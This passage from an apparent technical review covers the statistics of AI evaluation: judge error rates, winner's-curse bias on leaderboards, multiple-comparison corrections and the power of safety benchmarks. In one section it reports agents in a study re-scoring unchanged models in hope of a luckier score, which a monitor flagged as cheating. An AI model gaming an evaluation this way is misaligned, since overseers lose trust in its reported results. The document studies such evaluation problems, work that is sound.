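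The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries and that the ten highest values show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under changes in how people use a model, or for query volumes more than a thousand times larger than the test. For a model that receives billions of queries, the method is still an extrapolation.

### How judge errors change a failure rate

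Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. For a true failure rate p,

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

If two systems have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the first term:

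observed gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

Suppose a judge detects 90% of unsafe responses and falsely flags 5% of safe ones. A system with a true failure rate of 1% then has an observed failure rate of 0.90% + 4.95% = 5.85%, and about 85% of the flags are false. A second system with a true failure rate of 2% has an observed rate of 6.70%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the systems from 1 percentage point to 0.85, and the false flags add noise, so telling the systems apart takes about 12,800 items per system instead of 2,300.

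Such a judge also makes a clean run almost impossible, because it would falsely flag about 15 of 300 safe responses. People can review and discard the false flags, but this does not find the failures the judge missed. If no real failures remain after review, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n × TPR). For 300 items, that is 1.1% with a TPR of 90%, but 5% with a TPR of 20%.

If the judge's true positive rate is unknown, finding no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge flagged nothing in a batch from agents that handle customer transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it.

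### How accurate safety judges are

Researchers often check a judge by comparing its labels with human ones, but they do not always report how often the judge misses unsafe responses and how often it flags safe ones. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) found that the majority vote of five model judges agreed with the majority vote of three people on 92.2% of 500 responses. That is useful evidence, but if only 1% of responses were unsafe, a judge that labelled everything safe would agree with people 99% of the time.

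Error rates can also have misleading labels. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses checked. The other published figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and falsely flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The researchers call their failure rates lower bounds because the judge missed more unsafe responses than it falsely flagged safe ones. But for a system that rarely fails, the same judge would greatly overstate the failure rate by falsely flagging safe responses.

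The next table includes two other human checks, one from *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, and one from the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark. The table's last column applies the formula above to a system with a true failure rate of 1%.

| Human check | Responses | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Observed rate if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 1.6% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
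| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | about 13% | about 14% |
| Maple and colleagues | 859 | 16.4% | 37.9% | 38.4% |

None of these judges could measure a failure rate near 1% without human help. A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject, so its average accuracy may not apply to a particular category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence.

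### Correcting a score with human labels

An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example, (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5) recovers the true rate of 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for model judges. In practice, the error rates must also be estimated from responses that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore constructs intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test results and the human labels.

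This added uncertainty is worst for rare failures. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses and people label a random 100 of them to estimate the judge's errors. The table compares the corrected estimate with the failure rate in the 100 human labels alone.

| True failure rate | SE of the corrected estimate | SE from the 100 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 1% | 2.6 points | 1.0 points |

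The judge makes the estimate more precise when the failure rate is 25%, but at 1% using this correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because a small error in the estimated false positive rate is large compared with the failure rate. The true uncertainty is even greater, since 100 random responses would contain only about one unsafe response from which to estimate the true positive rate.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same idea to test whether a failure rate is below a limit α. They calculate the rate at which the judge would flag outputs if the failure rate were exactly α, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, and subtract a margin for uncertainty in the flag rate, TPR and FPR. They prove that this test is more powerful than one using human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, far above the limits that matter for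 severe harm.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the example judge's error rates were estimated from 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe human-labelled responses. A perfectly safe system would then pass only about a third of the time, even with 10,000 judge labels. If people instead labelled 1,100 of that system's own responses and found no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be below 0.3%.

Using the judge only where a mechanical rule cannot decide is more reliable. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assigned task, does this. Its main results are the violations that software could verify and the uncorrected total. It presents the rate corrected for the judge's estimated error rates as a sensitivity analysis, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on those estimates.

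### When the judge treats two systems differently

A shared judge gives a fair comparison only if its error rates are the same for both systems. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of the time and the judge detects 90% of each system's failures. If it falsely flags 5% of safe responses from the first and 10% from the second, perhaps because the second writes longer refusals, the observed failure rates are 13.5% and 18.0%. With 1,000 items per system, this false gap is 2.8 standard errors, and adding more items would make it more statistically significant.

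If the second system's true rate were 8%, its observed rate would be 16.4%, so it would look less safe than the first even though it was safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a significance test accounts for sampling variation but does not make two measurements comparable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified responses to study the problem, and reports that judge errors inflated published attack success rates and that an attack could appear to improve because its responses misled the judge.

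Estimating the error rates separately for each system solves this problem but multiplies the number of human labels needed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify any use of shared error rates and report how much TPR − FPR differs between systems, with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a warning against sharing error rates, but an interval that includes zero does not show that sharing them is safe.

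### The MLCommons results and what the consortium withheld

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, published in October 2026, shows that these problems are hard to solve in practice. Across eight systems, the rate of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. It rose by an average of about 21 points for the three smaller systems, but three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

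The judge's measured error rates do not fit these results. A judge with a false-positive rate of 37.9% would mark 37.9% of a perfectly safe system's responses as failures, about twice the rate observed under attack. The correction formula gives a true failure rate of −42%, which is impossible. The error rates from the 859 human-labelled responses therefore cannot apply to the full evaluation. Those responses all came from attacks, covered only 15 requests, and may have been harder to judge than the rest. Correcting the published figures would require error rates for the full evaluation.

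This also affects the gap between the two conditions. Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge. If the judge's rate of falsely flagging safe responses were about 8 percentage points higher under attack than at baseline, that alone could produce the average gap. The 21-point gap would need a much larger increase, which is less likely, but the calibration results do not rule it out.

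The researchers suggest that the three systems that did better under attack may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge may have misread the responses. Any small difference could also be due to chance, because each system's baseline comes from only 264 responses, which gives a rate near 11% a standard error of almost 2 percentage points.

Maple and colleagues argue that their grades are more reliable than absolute rates because each grade is based on a system's unsafe-response rate divided by that of a reference system judged in the same way. But division does not remove false flags. Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones, as in the earlier example. If the reference system's true rate is 1% and the tested system's is 4%, their observed rates would be 5.85% and 8.40%. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.4, and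 the tested system's grade would rise from "Poor" to "Good".

The consortium published results by hazard only for all systems combined. It had adopted a member organisation's proposal that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, but concluded that it could not meet this condition for individual systems, because the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts and any margin would reflect sampling alone. The small sample of 24 requests per hazard was another reason.

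Withholding these results was sensible, mainly because there are too few human labels. Even if the 859 labels were spread evenly over their 12 systems and the 11 hazards, each combination would have only six or seven. The yes-or-no verdicts are a smaller obstacle, since the correction formula works with them. The consortium plans a larger set of human labels, checked by more than one person, for the next version. To support results for each system and hazard, that set would need enough safe and unsafe responses from every combination, or good evidence that the judge's error rates are similar across them.

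## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A power calculation applies to a comparison that the evaluator chose before seeing any results, but developers often score many methods on one benchmark and report only the best. The highest score usually belongs to a method that was both good and lucky, so on average it overstates how good that method is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

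If 150 methods are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points, roughly what 200 items give at a score of 50%, the top-scoring method will on average look about 9 points better than it is. This is because the highest of 150 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.6 standard errors above the centre.

| Methods scored | Average excess of the best score | In points, if the SE is 3.5 |
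|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SE | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 SE | 5.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 SE | 7.9 |
| 150 | 2.65 SE | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SE | 11.3 |

A benchmark that works well for one planned comparison can fail when researchers pick the best of many noisy scores. With 200 items and independent errors, a useless method has a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly above the untrained model, but the best of 150 useless methods would do so about 45% of the time.

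### Correlated scores and real differences

Methods tested on the same items share some of the noise in their scores, and the shared noise doesn't affect which method scores highest. When every pair of scores has correlation r, the amount by which noise inflates the best score is multiplied by √(1 − r). For 150 methods, that amount falls from 9.3 points with no correlation to 6.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.9 at 0.9.

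The relevant correlation is the one between the scores used for ranking, which can differ greatly from the one between answers to individual questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of one small model on GSM8K and MMLU. The correlation between versions was about 0.90 for results on all questions pooled, but only 0.46 for overall scores. It was lower for overall scores because they weighted the two benchmarks equally, so the much smaller GSM8K accounted for 91% of their sampling variance, and the versions agreed less on GSM8K. Using 0.90 would underestimate the excess in the best score by more than half. The correlation between overall scores also depends on the unit of sampling, and rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions.

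Real differences between methods also reduce the bias, because more of the winner's lead then comes from quality. The next table assumes 150 methods whose true scores follow a bell curve, with independent errors and the same standard error of 3.5 points.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Best score above the average method | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 3.5 points | 13.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
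| 7 points | 20.7 | 16.6 | 4.1 |

Picking the highest score is still a sensible way to find a good method, but it is a mistake to report that score as an estimate of the method's quality.

### The bias on public leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on 14 benchmarks by resampling tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew about 270 of the 500 tasks. For each draw, they ranked the agents and compared the winner's score on the drawn tasks with its score on all 500. The correction is the average excess of the first score over the second, scaled down to the noise level of the full benchmark. The draws are smaller than the benchmark so that their noise outweighs the small observed gaps between nearly equal agents and gives each of them a realistic chance of winning.

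The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified both scored 79.2%, and the method estimated their excess at 0.9 points. If all 173 agents had been equally good, with independent errors, the excess would have been nearly 5 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of 50 tasks. Like a standard error, the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

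Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winners again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

They also report that 7 of the 13 new records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points. This comparison is a little harsh, because the previous record was also the best of many scores, so part of the excess from choosing the best score cancels. It is still a good reason to doubt records set by small margins.

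Corrections of this kind cannot account for unpublished scores. Yang and Chen recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In the simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer significant. Depending on how correlated the variants are, 27 of them require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were not significant even without hidden variants. One of the stronger leads would no longer be significant if the developer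 had tried three or more variants.

### The best of roughly 150 training methods

When comparing their agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues state that the agents' result is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The bias matters most in this comparison. The 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven kinds of misbehaviour, about four for each. If all the methods were equally good and equally noisy, luck alone would put the best of 150 about 1.6 standard errors above the best of four.

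The bias matters less for the claim that training helped. On three benchmarks of 200 items with baselines near 0.5, item noise produces a standard error of about 4 points in the share of headroom closed. The best of 150 equally good methods with independent errors would gain about 11 points by luck. That is nearly half of the 23.3% the agents closed on sycophancy within 150 methods, but only a small part of the 82% their best method closed on deception. The actual gain from luck could be smaller because the methods shared test items and often built on one another, but noise from training seeds adds to it.

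The researchers also tested methods from different parts of the leaderboard with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model improvises conversations to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the transcripts. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
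| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may produce only limited general improvement, that such small models may have little room left to improve, or that steady returns may only look flat on this scale. Luck among the top scores would produce the same pattern. The audit is too imprecise to distinguish these explanations, since each deception score has a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points and a real difference of 1 point could easily go undetected.

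### Scoring an unchanged model again

An agent can also exploit noise without inventing a new method. The monitor that Chen and colleagues used flagged 39 of 1,601 trajectories (records of the agents' work) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had scored an unchanged model again in the hope of a better result. One agent described the scoring as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

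In the earlier example of a system that scores 70% on 200 fixed items, response noise has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Keeping the best of five runs would raise the score by 3.4 points on average, and keeping the best of 20 would raise it by 5.4. Averaging five runs would add no bias and reduce the response noise to 1.3 points. Repetition is therefore harmless if the rules fix the number of runs in advance and use the average as the score.

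The study's rules forbid reporting the best of several seeds or evaluation runs, but an agent can still change a minor setting and submit the result as a new method, which gives it nearly the same second chance at a high score. A ban on re-scoring therefore removes only part of the bias from picking the best score, even if the monitor catches every violation.

### What a confirmation test can settle

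The direct remedy is to choose a winner on one set of results and measure it on another. A held-out benchmark, which nobody uses during the search, gives an unbiased score for a method only if its held-out score played no part in choosing it. Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on each leaderboard and selected the one with the highest held-out score for further testing. If the three were equally good, the selected method's held-out score would be about 0.85 standard errors too high, or 3 points on a 200-item benchmark. The researchers therefore treat this benchmark as part of the selection and separately report held-out results for each leaderboard's top method, which do not have this bias.

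A poor held-out result can also have causes other than luck. In one trial, the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the researchers retrained the winning method before testing it more widely. It closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Noise is unlikely to produce such a large gain, so the improvement was probably specific to that benchmark. New items from the same benchmark would test for luck, while a different benchmark also tests whether the improvement carries over.

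The study's final test was Petri, which the researchers had not used to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on it in almost every comparison, which is good evidence that the gains were not due to luck. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and graded them, so its errors could still affect the result. A final test also stops being final if researchers respond to a bad result by trying the runner-up, because that begins another round of selection.

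Retraining the winner with new seeds and collecting new responses shows whether the method's success depended on one lucky run, but if the items are the same, any luck with the items remains. Khan and K S trained their best system with three seeds, which scored 96.6%, 96.9% and 95.7%, and listed 96.6% on the leaderboard instead of the highest score.

Comparing whole searches requires repeating them. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their agents' research set-up, the best result on sycophancy varied from 17.1% to 29.4% of the headroom. Each figure was the best of 150, so the upward bias largely cancels when the figures are compared, but the randomness of each search remains. When the researchers repeated one condition, the result changed by more than the gaps between conditions.

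### Correcting for many comparisons

Leaderboard users who want to know which of many differences are real need a different remedy. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons at the 5% level, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5%, however the tests are related.

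The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with 0.05 × k/m. The last p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Five systems form ten pairs, which might give these results:

| Place | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
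|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | both |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.030 | neither |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.035 | neither |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.040 | neither |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.045 | neither |
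| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.050 | neither |

Without a correction, seven pairs would count as different. Bonferroni keeps two of them, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. The third-smallest p-value slightly exceeds its own threshold but still counts under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fifth-smallest meets its threshold.

Srinivasan and Menzies applied both corrections to McNemar's exact test separately for each of seven agent benchmarks. The table gives the share of pairs that remained significantly different.

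| Benchmark | Pairs | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 105 | 79% | 78% | 64% |
| GAIA | 595 | 69% | 68% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 561 | 63% | 60% | 37% |
| CORE-Bench | 1,830 | 41% | 33% | 5% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 1,081 | 32% | 20% | 4% |
| SciCode | 703 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 496 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

About 1,630 of the 5,371 pairs, or 30%, remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The usual guarantee for that method does not cover every kind of dependence between tests, and these pairs share both agents and tasks, as Srinivasan and Menzies acknowledge. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence but requires a large gap between agents on a small benchmark. With 1,830 comparisons on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench, one agent would have to solve at least 17 tasks that the other failed, a gap of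 38 percentage points, compared with 13 for a single comparison.

Correcting for multiple comparisons eliminates fewer significant results on a leaderboard with fewer systems and larger differences. Khan and K S found 55 of 78 pairs significantly different at the 1% level, and 48 remained so after a Bonferroni correction. Their protocol also requires anyone claiming a difference to state how many comparisons they made.

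Neither correction changes the scores. A winner can pass the strictest threshold and still have an inflated score, so its lead needs a fresh measurement as well.

### What to settle before the search

An admission rule based on a baseline score and a minimum number of items cannot control this bias, because it doesn't limit how many methods will compete. The rule would have to state the number of comparisons in advance. If a developer tests 150 methods against the untrained model with a Bonferroni correction, the multiplier in the minimum detectable effect (MDE) rises from 2.80 to 4.43. For separate samples of 200 items at a score near 50%, the MDE rises from 14 points to 22.

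The rule would also have to limit how many times a developer may score each model, and use the average as the result. Minor variants of a method should count towards the total number of methods, or the limit on re-scoring will have little effect.

Finally, the rule would have to specify the confirmation test, its size and the number of finalists. A developer can then try any number of candidates and test only the best one on unused items. That test is a single comparison, so it needs no correction. With three finalists and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% with separate samples would take about 515 items per system instead of 385. If no finalist passes, the developer should report that and test any further candidate on new items.

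## What guidance asks for and what published benchmarks test

Public bodies have begun to advise evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, but the most detailed document leaves the target difference and the number of comparisons to the evaluator. The three most important texts are a NIST draft, the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The first two are voluntary guidance. Signing the EU code is also optional, but developers who sign it commit to its requirements.

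### The NIST draft and the objections from Princeton

NIST released its draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary practices for technical staff who select benchmarks, run them and report the results. In July the Network was still referring evaluators to the draft. In November NIST opened a second consultation, on measuring uplift (the extra help an AI system gives its user), with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

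Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the first draft practice by practice. The draft's statistical advice separates the randomness of a model's responses from the variation due to the choice of items, the same two parts that NIST AI 800-3 later modelled. The draft warns that prompt format and task conditions may add variation that the analysis leaves out. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. Publishing item-level results could greatly improve resolvability, because outsiders need them to run a paired comparison.

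The main objection from researchers at Princeton University is that the draft treats the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran every task five times in their own study of 14 frontier models. They argue that an average score doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks, whose failures a developer can work on, from one that fails unpredictably.

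Whether a benchmark can distinguish two agents depends on the metric as well as the number of items. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks on average. One always completes the same 70%, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. Their expected scores are equal, so no number of items would separate them by average score. But if each agent attempts every task five times, the first never gives a mixed result on a task, while the second does so on about 83% of them. Ten tasks would then be plenty to tell the agents apart.

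Repeated runs help much less when a benchmark has too few items, because they cannot remove the noise that comes from the choice of items. The researchers do not ask NIST to require a power analysis or a smallest detectable difference.

They also want evaluators to report worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures, which needs more data than their five runs per task provide. If an agent attempts 200 tasks five times each without a severe failure, the upper bound on its severe failure rate is about 0.3%, provided all 1,000 runs are independent. If the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the 1,000 runs carry no more information than 200, and the bound is 1.5%.

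### Power analysis "where possible"

The Network comes closest to asking for a test of whether real differences can be told from noise. It warns that benchmarks that are "too easy or too hard" are not useful for comparing models, and it tells evaluators of frontier models to watch for saturation. It says that "where possible, evaluators should use power analysis" to choose the number of items, and it asks for standard errors or intervals with the results.

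An evaluator must specify a target difference to run a power analysis. The Network does not suggest what that difference should be or how much power is enough, and it lets evaluators weigh power against cost. Its glossary describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods and objectives before collecting data, as best practice. An evaluator who preregistered the target difference and the resulting number of items would have done most of a resolvability test.

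The same document also gives advice that makes that test harder to pass. It says that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to bring out a model's abilities should do so on separate items, and the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for this tuning and 20% to 30% for the reported score. Separate items keep evaluators from reporting a score that is high only because they picked the best of many noisy results. But this split leaves a 200-item benchmark with only 40 to 60 items for the final evaluation, and at a score of 50% the MDE for separate samples rises from 14 points to between 26 and 31. To detect a 10-point difference, an evaluator would need 1,300 to 1,950 items in total rather than about 390. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark could reasonably keep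 more items for the final score. The power analysis has to use the number of items in that final set.

The document has a larger gap in its scope. It mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes tests of safeguards (even automated refusal tests) and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most safety benchmarks, including the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and the suites that Chen and colleagues used, contain these excluded kinds of test. The same statistical power calculations apply to them, but the advice on difficulty does not, since an easy benchmark can still be used to check whether a model stays within a limit.

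### The EU code

Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in the Network's document. Internal validity usually means that the conclusion follows from the test, without errors in design or analysis. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions.

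Resolvability arguably belongs under internal validity, because a developer who reports that a fix worked when the gain is well within the noise has drawn a conclusion that the test does not support. Reproducibility offers limited protection, because if a second laboratory uses the same items, any luck in their selection affects its results too.

### How the rule sets compare

The table answers five questions about each set of rules. The answers for the NIST draft come from the Princeton comment, and those for the EU code come from the Network's footnote. "Unknown" means that these sources don't give the answer. The Inspect Evals row covers the priorities in its contribution guide, and the last two rows cover only the rules for admitting benchmarks or prompts.

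| Rule set | Ceiling or floor | Minimum item count | Noise estimated | MDE stated | Gap tested against noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| International Network | No figure, but not "too easy or too hard" | No figure, but power analysis where possible | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
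| Inspect Evals | Prefers tests that are hard for frontier models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Prefers tests that separate models, but specifies no method |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.9 and 0.05 | 25 | No | No | No |
| MLCommons prompt selection | At least 2 of 12 systems unsafe, then the safest preferred | 24 prompts chosen per hazard | No | No | No |

Researchers who needed a working rule set a specific number of items, while the Network, which had to write for every kind of capability test, asked for a power analysis "where possible". A power analysis is the better guide because the number of items needed varies so much with the baseline and the target difference. But it's easier to skip, because anyone can check whether a benchmark has 25 items, but outsiders can't check a power analysis unless the evaluator publishes it.

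### What reviews of published benchmarks found

*BetterBench* (2024), an early attempt to check benchmark quality systematically, applied 46 criteria to 24 benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 198 (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

A benchmark's developers can acknowledge uncertainty without measuring it, so the figure is not reassuring. Yu and colleagues report that safety benchmarks typically give a single estimate with no confidence interval. Efforts to reduce uncertainty mostly concern agreement between judges or human annotators. Some developers publish 95% intervals, but few repeat whole runs or vary the prompts. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard their exact counts as indicative.

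Two other counts suggest that the omission has little to do with technical difficulty. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only metric is a pass-or-fail rate, for which a basic confidence interval requires only the score and the number of items. In addition, 89% use fixed data, so two systems can answer the same items, which allows a paired comparison wherever item-level results are available.

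To illustrate their recommendations, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in scenarios about suicide attempts was around 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%. The ratio comes mostly from their assumption that GPT-5.6 Sol's platform reaches 59% of the relevant users and Claude Sonnet 5's reaches 3%. It may help a regulator decide where to look first, but it isn't evidence that one model is less safe, and adding test items would not change that. The model that graded the responses agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items (95% Wilson interval, 59% to 88%).

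### What the existing suites can detect

Kaur calculated the power of eight safety suites to detect a fix that halves a failure rate of 1%. None reached 80%. These are the four suites with individually reported figures:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

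The figures match a one-sided test on separate samples. With a two-sided test, SafetyBench's chance of detection would be about 47%. At a failure rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had enough power to detect a halving of that rate, so a suite that is adequate for a model that fails often can be inadequate for one that rarely fails.

A paired test could reliably detect the improvement on the largest of these suites but not on the smaller ones. The best case for such a test is that the safer system fails only on prompts where the other also fails. The two systems would then disagree on about ten SafetyBench prompts, and McNemar's exact test, which needs at least six disagreements, would detect the improvement about 95% of the time. On AdvBench they would disagree on two or three prompts, and the test would detect the improvement about 5% of the time. For the smaller suites, an evaluator would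 need more prompts or repeated responses.

When a benchmark uses a model to grade responses on a scale, the usual error bar, computed by resampling the items, can also be smaller than the smallest difference a single judge can reliably detect. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the error bar extended 0.34 to 0.49 points to each side, while the detectable difference was 0.58 to 1.24 points. The researchers attribute the gap to variation in the judge, which resampling the items doesn't capture. If they define detectable as 80% power, however, the detectable difference would be 1.4 times the error bar's length on each side even with a perfect judge, so only the larger ratios clearly point to judge noise.

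Their comparison of neighbouring systems does not depend on that definition. Adjacent systems in the true top ten differed by an average of 0.010 to 0.013 points, less than a fortieth of the smallest detectable difference. A single judge put such neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges barely helped. Yet when the researchers compared a system with itself, the false alarm rate was only 2.5%. The protocol would therefore have passed a check for false alarms even though it could hardly rank the top systems.

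The usual rules can be applied to DualChem, a recent benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it in partnership with the NIST centre that also drafts the evaluation guidance. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%. Those scores are far from the ceiling and the floor, and 600 questions is 24 times the minimum that Chen and colleagues set. For separate samples at a score of 50%, the MDE is 8 points, so the benchmark can distinguish the best models from typical ones, but many models with adjacent scores are likely to be too close to rank. DualChem also measures whether models answer questions they have recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale found that they usually did,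 and the smallest difference this measure can detect depends on how often they answered.

### Reasons to leave the test out

#### Cost

Good items can be expensive. The legal dataset mentioned at the start cost $2 million for 510 contracts, and with that many items the MDE is 8.8 points for separate samples near 50%. Halving it would take about 1,500 more contracts and, at the same price, another $6 million. Requiring a small MDE would exclude many benchmarks written by experts and might encourage developers to pad their benchmarks with template-generated items.

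This is a good argument against a strict limit, but not against calculating and publishing the MDE. The calculation takes one line, and free software covers the more complicated cases. Every statistical routine in the *evalci* package is decades old, according to its description. A small benchmark with a published MDE of 20 points is still useful to someone looking for a large effect, and everyone else can see that it may miss smaller ones. The developers would have to count independent scenarios rather than versions of the same template, or they could lower the published MDE just by adding versions.

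#### No agreed difference

People haven't agreed how large a difference in safety matters, and benchmark developers can also object on that ground. They may never agree, because a one-point rise in failures means something different for rude replies than for help with weapons. But developers can report the MDE without choosing a threshold. For a 200-item benchmark, they could list the MDE with separate samples as 14.0 points at a score of 50%, 12.8 at 70% and 8.4 at 90%. Users can then compare the relevant figure with the difference that matters for their decision.

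In the procedure from *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, the user declares an acceptable loss, looks up how often similar models disagreed on the benchmark, and calculates the number of items needed from that rate. Measured disagreement rates are available for eleven families of benchmarks. For any other benchmark, the user has to measure the rate on the two models being compared.

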